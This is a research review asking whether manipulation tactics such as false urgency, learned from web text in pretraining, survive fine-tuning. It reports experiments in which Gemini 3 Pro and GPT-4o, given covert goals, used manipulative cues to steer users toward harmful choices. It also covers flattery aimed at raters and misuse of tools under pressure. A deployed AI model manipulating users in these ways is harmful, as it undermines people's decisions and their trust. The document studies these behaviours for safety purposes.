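# Do Persuasion and Manipulation Tactics Learned in Pretraining Survive Fine-Tuning?

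## What would it mean for a tactic to survive fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers build one in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. During post-training, which is far shorter, developers train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training is a kind of fine-tuning, the general name for further training of an existing model.

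Pretraining data includes advertising, propaganda and scam letters, so a model that predicts it well has learned something about how people manipulate each other in writing. Developers want post-training to produce an assistant that doesn't manipulate people. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, partly because a model that has lost a tactic looks the same in ordinary use as one that has only stopped showing it.

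False urgency is one example of such a tactic. A seller tells a hesitating customer that an offer is about to run out when it isn't. *UserLM-R1* (2026), a paper on models that play customers, includes a sales dialogue in which a tired office worker is told that there are "only 2 spots left" and that the deadline is midnight. The tactic rushes people into deciding before they check the claim, which is roughly why researchers class it as manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) include false urgency or scarcity among the eight manipulative cues they count.

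### A sales pitch on its way through training

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text accurately. If a web page reads "Hurry, only 2 spots left", the model does better by giving "left" a high probability after "spots", whether or not the claim was true. It also predicts better if it learns that such lines are common on pages selling online courses and very rare in chemistry papers. The training data includes consumer advice that describes the trick and warns against it. So the base model, the model that pretraining produces, learns the tactic, where it is usually used, and a fair amount of commentary on it.

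The later stages are easiest to follow in a model whose makers have published everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for each stage and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Mid-training still rewards accurate prediction, but the text leans toward mathematics, code and question answering, and the developers deliberately added instructions with answers and worked reasoning. This mix presumably contains little sales copy. However, the "base" model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like writing before post-training officially starts.

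Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. Suppose one example is a request for an email selling a pottery class, and the example answer invents no deadline. Training on it makes the model more likely to write honest sales emails. If none of the examples involves selling, SFT can affect false urgency only indirectly, through what the model generalizes from polite answers about other things. SFT also never shows the model that an answer is bad. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the next stage, unlike SFT, does give negative feedback.

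Preference optimization compares whole answers and trains the model to produce the preferred kind. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without the second model. Whether either method encourages false urgency depends on how the preferred answers are chosen. Someone reading as a marketer may well pick the email with the false midnight deadline, while someone following honesty guidelines should reject it. Often no person makes the choice. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from a fairly large model and the rejected ones from a tiny one, so the training favoured whatever the larger model did differently, without anyone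 having to judge sales tactics.

Many developers, including Olmo's, add a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This round rewards correct answers, so it has little direct bearing on how a model writes a pitch.

A model could therefore acquire the habit in two ways, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes both. The simplest is by imitating manipulative text in the pretraining data, which developers can't easily filter out because manipulation is often subtle. The other is through training on human approval, which gives a model an incentive to win raters' approval by any means that works, including an authoritative tone that makes a wrong answer seem right. Carroll and colleagues add that this incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because a system may lack the data,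 training or capacity to discover the rewarded tactic.

### The arithmetic of preference optimization

In preference optimization the developer asks for two things at once: high reward, and little departure from the model as it stood before. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old ones. Lambert works through the derivation. With some rearranging, the combined goal turns into a single KL divergence between the new model and a reweighted copy of the old one. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical, so the ideal result is the reweighted copy itself:

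p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is one possible reply, and r is the reward for that reply. The old model gave the reply with probability p_old, and the ideal new model gives it with probability p_new. The developer sets β (beta), which controls how close the new model stays to the old one. The smaller β is, the more the reward changes the probabilities. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Z(x) is the sum of p_old × exp(r/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

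Suppose the old model uses false urgency in 2% of its sales emails, and all its other sales emails earn equal reward. The odds of a manipulative email are then 2 to 98. If raters like the manipulative version and its reward is 3β higher, the odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, to roughly 40 to 98, which is a probability of about 29%. If its reward is 3β lower, the odds shrink by the same factor and the probability falls to about 0.1%. A penalty of 10β reduces it to around one in a million. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, because the formula multiplies the old probability by a positive number.

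*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result by treating the original model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) repeats this interpretation with β included explicitly. Under this interpretation, pretraining always remains part of the calculation.

The same multiplication can also make a very rare tactic much more frequent. A tactic with a one-in-a-million probability and a reward advantage of 10β ends up at about 2%. So if a finished model uses false urgency in 2% of its sales emails, we can't tell from that behaviour whether it inherited the habit entirely from pretraining, which neither rewarded nor punished it, or acquired nearly all of it from the raters' preferences.

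All of this describes the optimum of an ideal objective, which real training may not reach. The 2022 paper notes that a model with a fixed set of adjustable numbers may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. Training also uses a limited set of prompts. Reinforcement learning updates a model on replies it has just written, so if no training prompt calls for a sales pitch, the penalty for false urgency never directly applies. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one more, an effect Lambert calls preference displacement. The lost probability must go to other answers, and some researchers suspect that it goes to behaviour the preference data never covered. Lambert says the practical effect is not well known, but a tactic nobody thought to penalize could become a little more common.

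### Ability and tendency

A model that writes false urgency into one email in a thousand can still write it. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. The two need different measurements, but people often confuse them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that many tests of propensity partly measure capability or the workings of a refusal policy instead. For example, if a model answers "I can't help with that" to a request for a pushy sales email, its answer shows its policy on such requests but very little about its skill.

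More of a capability is generally better, but a propensity can be too weak as well as too strong. An assistant trained so hard against urgency that it won't mention tomorrow's tax deadline has a different fault from one that invents deadlines. A test that counted every mention of a deadline as manipulation would score that assistant as a success.

The same model's tendencies also vary with circumstances. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google, had Gemini 3 Pro argue for or against public policies with human participants. When the researchers gave it a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the eight cues. When they gave it the covert goal but told it not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. A second model judged the replies, and appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds a wider gap in models'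 use of tools they should leave alone. Models with low rates in standard tests, such as 2.2% for OpenAI's o3, reached rates of up to 59.3% under pressure. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a tendency.

It also isn't clear that the ability should be removed, because a model with no concept of false urgency couldn't warn anyone about it. In the *UserLM-R1* dialogue, the simulated customer recognizes the two remaining spots and the midnight deadline as typical pressure tactics.

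### Possible fates, and how to tell them apart

Post-training could remove the tactic, so that the model can no longer use it. It could suppress the tactic, so that the model still can use it but does so less often. It could leave the tactic unchanged, most plausibly where the post-training data didn't cover selling. Or it could redirect the tactic from closing a sale to winning over the person who rates the answer, through unearned confidence or flattery. On a rival account, the tactic doesn't survive from pretraining at all. Post-training teaches it afresh because it earns reward, and the base model's grasp of it hardly matters.

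Some of the tests examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. Researchers have found that many traits correspond to directions in the space of activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, find such a direction by having a model write in a given character and then in the opposite one, averaging the activations in each case and subtracting one average from the other. Steering means adding a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model answers a neutral question. If the trait appears in the answer, the model still has the internal mechanisms to produce it. They also found that directions from early pretraining checkpoints could steer the finished Olmo 3.

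A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations without researchers having to name a trait first. It is a small, separate network that learns to reconstruct those activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then check which texts activate each entry, and might find one that responds to countdown offers. That entry would show that the model represents countdown offers, but not whether it uses the representation to recognize them, write them, or both.

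The table sets out what each account predicts for false urgency.

| Fate | Ordinary use | Explicit request | Steering | Brief retraining | Checkpoints compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Absent | Absent, or as clumsy as from a model that never met it | No effect | As slow as teaching a model that never met it | Ability present early, gone later |
| Suppressed | Rare | Appears, perhaps after coaxing | Brings it back | Returns after a few examples | Ability steady, frequency drops |
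| Unchanged | As common as in the base model | Appears | Works as well as in the base model | Nothing to restore | Ability and frequency steady |
| Redirected | Rare in sales talk, common where it wins approval | Appears | One direction drives both uses | Sales use returns quickly | Sales use falls as approval-seeking rises |
| Taught afresh | Present | Appears | Only a direction from the later model works | Nothing to restore | Absent from the base model even on request, then appears |

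None of these tests is conclusive on its own. A request that spells the tactic out ("tell them there are only two places left") supplies most of what the test is supposed to detect. Changing the activations strongly enough can distort a model's writing in many ways, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran controls with random and shuffled directions. Brief retraining also needs a control because, as Lambert points out, a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. A quick return of false urgency is weak evidence that the tactic survived unless the same examples have also been given to a comparable model that never learned it, and such models are rare.

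Comparing checkpoints is the most direct way to tell whether a tactic was inherited from pretraining or learned during fine-tuning. This requires developers to release their intermediate models, and the comparison has to account for the assistant-style text that mid-training now includes. The answer may also depend on the amount of post-training. Lambert has long described post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out what the base model already contains, but now expects this to hold mainly for lighter post-training. Frontier developers devote a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which leaves more room for models to develop habits that their base models barely had.

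## How is manipulation told apart from legitimate persuasion and measured?

Comparing checkpoints only helps if researchers know what counts as manipulation. A sales email that mentions a deadline could be manipulative or just informative, and people disagree about where the difference lies. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the definitions that Google DeepMind now uses in its tests. It defines persuasion as influence on someone's beliefs or actions that they could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, because a serious threat leaves no realistic way to refuse.

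Persuasion is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. False urgency is usually deceptive, but a seller may also manipulate a customer without saying anything false, for example by making them feel guilty for taking up an hour of the seller's time.

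These definitions concern what a text is likely to do to its reader, so they apply to a language model whether or not it has intentions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning toward some objective, but note that researchers don't agree on how to establish this.

### What the philosophers disagree about

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026), groups most theories of manipulation into three families. They describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

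Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, because we usually know when someone is arguing with us or threatening us. The definition also helps classify nudges, which are changes to the setting in which people choose. A nutrition label is visible and helps people think, so Susser and colleagues don't count it as manipulation. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulation, although the benefit may justify it.

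However, a lot of ordinary manipulation isn't hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone does so openly, and most people notice a guilt trip while it is happening. Susser and colleagues reply that an obvious guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one.

Noggle's 1996 account belongs to the trickery family. On this account, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Nagging doesn't obviously do this, so in 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgment. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will cover every case and treats manipulation as a matter of degree.

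The choice of theory affects what a test of a language model should count as manipulation. Suppose a shopper sees a countdown clock, suspects that it is fake, and buys anyway because the countdown is stressful. The influence isn't hidden and the shopper holds no false belief, so a strict version of either theory would not count this as manipulation, although Noggle's later account would.

### Three hard cases

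True but one-sided arguments are the most common difficulty in telling manipulation from persuasion. An assistant might list four real advantages of a pottery class and leave out the cancellation fee. Every sentence is true, but El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion that concern them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that selecting accurate information can be manipulative. The judgment depends largely on what the reader thinks the speaker is doing. A lawyer's closing speech is one-sided too, but the jury knows which side the lawyer is on. The same words from a supposedly neutral assistant are more troubling, and nobody could tell the two situations apart from the text alone.

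Honest emotional appeals are hard to classify for a different reason. A graphic photograph of a smoker's lungs may persuade people without telling them anything new, yet few would call it manipulative. Noggle (1996) considers whether the emotion fits the facts, which seems the right test, but researchers don't always include it in their measures. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear only if the speaker exaggerates or invents a danger. Their definition of an appeal to guilt has no such condition, so it could cover a truthful remark that leaving a dog in a hot car is cruel. Even their definition of false urgency, which mentions pressing someone to act by stressing a limited timeframe, doesn't say that the deadline must be false.

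An assistant can also flood a person with accurate facts, producing thirty true claims in the time the person needs to check one. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in terminology the audience can't understand are manipulation "masked as rational persuasion", and similar reasoning could apply to the volume of claims. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a stricter test, under which manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. By that test, a model that selects facts only because they change opinions is arguably manipulating people, even if every fact is correct. This matters in practice because large persuasion experiments have found that factual density is one of the main things that makes models persuasive.

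El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the two kinds of persuasion often occur together. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on exercise but also shames the client about their body. Labeling whole conversations as manipulative or not would hide this mixture, which is one reason to count individual tactics.

### Harm from the method and harm from the result

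El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two ways persuasion can harm someone. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, whatever they decide. Outcome harm is harm that results from the decision, and even rational persuasion can lead to it. For example, an assistant might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

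The idea of process harm explains why manipulating people for their own good still seems questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend out of returning to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way. However, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy must be shown empirically. If so, counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies doesn't by itself show that the replies harmed anyone.

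The EU AI Act puts much more weight on the result. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the opening of Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that aim to materially distort behaviour or have that effect. The ban applies only if the practice also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a manipulative method alone isn't enough.

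The EU AI Act's prohibition on manipulation applies even when nobody meant to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but must explain the system's objectives.

The two tests can classify the same system differently. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices among those unlikely to cause significant harm, but El-Sayed and colleagues would presumably still find process harm in them. An email that invents a deadline to sell a cheap pottery class is manipulative because of its method, but it probably falls outside Article 5's ban, although consumer law may forbid it. A developer could therefore comply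 with Article 5 while its model still invents deadlines whenever the stakes are low.

Akbulut and colleagues give practical reasons not to measure only significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on participants, and many small harms may add up across a society. Before a release, a developer can also observe a model's behavior far more reliably than it can predict the eventual effects on users.

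### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues studied Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They used propensity, measured with the eight cues, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs and actions changed, as a proxy for outcome harm.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and the rest read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards argued for one side. Afterwards participants gave their view again and had chances to act on it:

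- In the policy experiments they could sign a petition, and then donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group.
- In finance they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser, and stake an extra real bonus of about $1 on their chosen split.
- In health they chose between two supplements, typically a fast one with side effects and a slower, gentler one. They could consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

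The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

Half of the chat participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues, and half to a model given only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. The table's percentages are calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway toward the end of the scale.

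| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: committed money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: committed money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
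| Health: committed money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The policy results are the most informative because policy is the only domain in which the researchers counted cues. The model instructed to manipulate used them in 30.3% of replies, against 8.8% for the other model, yet the two changed beliefs almost equally often, and the small differences weren't statistically significant. Most of the persuasion there seems to have come from ordinary advocacy, or at least from something the eight cues don't capture.

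The instruction did have an effect elsewhere, strengthening more beliefs in finance and changing more minds in health. The frequency of manipulation therefore doesn't consistently predict success, but the study doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective.

Individual cues also had mixed associations with success. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour. Conversations in which it disparaged another group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user, were more likely to change beliefs. These are correlations, not corrected for multiple comparisons. A model may well appeal to fear or guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make the cue look ineffective even if it helped a little.

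The chatbot affected spending much less than stated belief. It clearly increased money commitments only in finance. There, the odds of staking the bonus were 1.52 times as high with the model told to use cues as with the cards, and 1.38 times as high with the other model. The bonus went into whatever split the participant had chosen, so staking it may show confidence in their own plan as much as agreement with the model.

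Health was the exception. With only a covert goal, the model strengthened fewer beliefs there than the cards did. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety guardrails on medical topics may have made its responses duller. They also suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been more convincing than the finance cards, which looked like analysts' opinions.

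Results from one country didn't carry over well to another. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing to commit money even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

### Measuring movement toward a bad choice

A change of belief isn't necessarily harmful, and the DeepMind study mostly didn't specify which choice was better for the participant. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did specify this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, where 233 participants considered everyday problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For example, someone buying a fitness tracker could choose a suitable model, an overpriced one, a cheap one with a costly subscription, or a pre-order that looked like a scam. In an emotional problem about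 a conflict with a close friend, the good option was to address the conflict constructively, and the harmful ones included withdrawal and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version was meant to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal, set by a prompt that offered 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. The third version had the same goal and was also given a list of established manipulation strategies.

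In the financial problems, 28.3% of decisions shifted toward a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral assistant, compared with 61.4% for the manipulative assistant and 59.6% for the one that also had the list. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two, which doesn't match its detailed results.) The emotional problems showed the same pattern at lower levels, with 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The neutral results are a reason for caution, because some decisions got worse even though the assistant wasn't trying to make them worse.

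The list of strategies added almost nothing, so the finished GPT-4o model could evidently manipulate users effectively without it, though the experiment doesn't show where that ability came from. The prompt also told both manipulative versions to consider the user's vulnerabilities, and supplied the user's personality traits. False urgency appeared in only 3.0% of the third version's financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones. That version relied far more on making the user feel good and on diverting attention.

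The design is limited because the choices were hypothetical, the ratings were self-reported, and the researchers decided which option was best. Their judgment is easy to defend when an option is a scam, but harder for some choices about how to cope with a friend. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be easier to manipulate.

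### What the instruments miss

Measuring belief before and after a conversation involves real people but reveals little about how they were persuaded. Someone whose belief moves from 40 to 75 may have heard a good argument or a bad one. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy. Neither study included an assistant that openly declared its side and argued honestly for it, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of manipulation.

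Carroll and colleagues point out that people's views change without any manipulation, often for the better, so a person's starting view is a poor baseline for judging harm. Scoring rules can also distort the results. In the DeepMind study, a move from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides, but a move from 60 to 75 doesn't count as strengthening.

A judge model is a language model that reads replies and labels the tactics in them. It is practical to run on thousands of conversations, and so on many checkpoints. Akbulut and colleagues found that their judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples, measured against experts' labels, but only 57.3% accurate on a set of harder cases, measured against labels from other human raters. On a small sample of hard cases, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and their agreement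 with lay raters was slightly below zero. The gap between the two versions of Gemini is probably too large to be explained by labeling errors, but a difference of two or three points between checkpoints could be.

Judges also detect only what is on their list. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation measures attempts at persuasion, and propaganda detectors identify rhetorical techniques. The eight DeepMind cues include neither flattery nor selective omission, although El-Sayed and colleagues discuss both. If post-training replaced false urgency with flattery, the count of these cues would show an improvement, and detecting the flattery would require a separate measure of sycophancy.

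Simulated users cost less than human participants and avoid some of the ethical problems, since no real person is at risk. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play participants with varying expertise and resistance. Cue rates were 64.5% under instructions to manipulate and 22.3% with only the covert goal. The order was the same as with human participants, but both rates were more than twice as high, so rates from simulated conversations shouldn't be used to predict rates in real ones. Unlike the human study, the simulations also tested a model instructed only to help the user decide. This condition is the closest to ordinary use, and in it the model used manipulative cues in 1.9% of its replies.

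Asking people what they thought of the conversation is the weakest way to measure manipulation. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 86.8% of participants in the financial group found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Users were more suspicious of the version with the list of strategies, though it was no more effective. Without being asked, 28.9% of its financial users mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the plain manipulative version. In the DeepMind policy experiments, participants rated two versions of Gemini almost equally helpful (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5), even though one used manipulative cues more than three times as often. High user ratings are therefore poor evidence that an assistant isn't manipulating people, which is a problem for any training method that relies on such ratings.

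## How much sales talk, propaganda and deceit is in the pretraining data?

Models can inherit manipulative habits from pretraining only if the pretraining data contains manipulative text. It probably does, since such text is common on the web, but researchers have counted only some kinds, mainly advertising and state media.

A model can learn three things from sales talk, propaganda and deceit, and from writing about them. It can learn claims, such as that a course will double your income or that a government is popular. It can learn techniques for getting people to accept a claim, such as false urgency. It can also learn about these techniques from fraud warnings, marketing textbooks and novels about swindlers. A model might repeat a government's claims without any persuasive technique, in the flat tone of an encyclopedia, or it might use false urgency by inventing a deadline for a product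 it has never read about. A model that had read only fraud warnings could probably still write a passable scam letter. The question of whether tactics survive fine-tuning is mostly about techniques, but nearly all the available figures measure something else.

### Advertising and opinion

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of it into 24 formats, after basic cleaning and deduplication. They used a small classifier trained on a large language model's labels for a sample of pages. Product pages made up 11.5% of the text, second to personal blogs at 22.9%. Adding spam and short ads, organizations' announcements and their "about us" pages brings the total to 18.8%. These formats usually promote something, but they also include university course descriptions and notices from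 government agencies.

A different classifier gives a similar figure for advertising. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) sorts English web text by register, roughly its genre, and classes 10.8% as advertising, which includes commercial sites, and 5.4% as opinion. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a less thoroughly cleaned version of the same collection and found almost as many tokens of opinion (416 billion) as of advertising (421 billion). The percentages presumably count pages, and opinion pieces tend to be longer, which could explain the difference.

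These studies count pages by type, so they don't directly measure claims, persuasion techniques or knowledge about those techniques. A page that lists a bookshelf's price and dimensions is promotional but not manipulative, and a page classed as a personal blog may promote a miracle cure. The advertising share is therefore not an estimate of how much text is manipulative, or a reliable upper limit on it.

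### What quality filters take out

Developers usually score the pages in a crawl for quality and train only on the best. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular filters by selecting the top 30 billion or so tokens with each. FineWeb-Edu's filter scores pages for educational value, while DCLM's scores them for resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each format's percentage of the text.

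| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organizations' announcements | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and short ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organizations' "about us" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Essays, editorials and similar nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

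The four promotional formats fall from 18.8% of the text to 8.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 5.1% with DCLM. That still leaves a great deal. In a corpus as large as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, 5% would be about 300 billion tokens, more than everything Wettig and colleagues sorted. (Olmo 3's developers used their own filters, so this only illustrates the scale.)

Editorials and essays become more common under both filters, and experiments by Myntti and colleagues suggest why developers would be happy with that. The researchers trained small models on one register at a time and tested them on nine standard benchmarks, none of which measures how a model persuades people. The model trained on advertising was among the three worst and did worse than random guessing on a set of hard science questions. The model trained on opinion came fourth among the individual registers, and adding opinion to a mixture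 of instructions and descriptions raised scores considerably. A developer who follows benchmark scores will therefore tend to remove advertising and keep opinion, although the opinion register includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, much of which is meant to persuade.

Filters also let some marketing through, partly because a single score combines many qualities. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained the *propella-1* models to label documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias, or how much commercial interests affect a document's objectivity. They checked 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large English corpus, and found heavy or pure marketing even in the tier labeled "high". For example, a mattress company's guide to choosing a mattress could be well written and informative and still steer readers toward its own products. Commercial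 bias is closer to manipulation than page format is, but the label doesn't show which persuasion technique a document uses. They also found that commercial bias varied widely between languages in a corpus whose makers had processed every language the same way, so the English figures may not apply to other languages.

### State media in different languages

Differences between languages are much larger for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched a list of 1,183 state media web addresses against two open pretraining corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing repeats across crawls. "State media" includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the state controls each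 outlet's editorial line.

In English, state media supplied only about 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl, but the share was far higher in some languages with little text online. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Language | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of state media pages | Controlled outlets, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
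| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |

The shares for Russian and Chinese were only 1.0% and 0.2%, because those languages have so much other text online.

Among English state media pages, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise at the end came mainly because independent publishers blocked the crawlers. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels reflect a recent reclassification of the agency that runs Voice of America. With the 2022 labels, the proportion rises from 33% to 82%.

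Again, this is a count of publishers, so a state broadcaster's weather forecasts count as much as its editorials. Li and colleagues didn't count persuasive techniques, and they examined claims only in a case study of Russian and Ukrainian outlets, where one side wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and the other that Russia "annexed" it. Some developers already try to remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a training corpus.

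### Chinese state media, from the data to the finished model

The 0.2% figure for Chinese probably understates state influence by a lot, because other websites copy state media. To find this copied text, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

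About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents, or about 0.2% of the total, came from a known government or news site. The two studies therefore agree surprisingly well, although they used different corpora and the agreement may be a coincidence.

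Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether GPT and Claude models had memorized the Chinese state's phrasing. They chose 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed 3% to 10% of them almost exactly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

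To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining copies of Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text. Some copies were trained on scripted articles, some on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and some on general Chinese web text. Every copy then received the same supervised fine-tuning on English instructions. Nearly 80% of the time, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a copy that had received the fine-tuning alone. The other texts had weaker effects. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

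Claims learned in pretraining survived fine-tuning in this experiment, but the conditions favoured survival. The model was trained on the state articles immediately before a fairly light round of fine-tuning, and there was no preference optimization.

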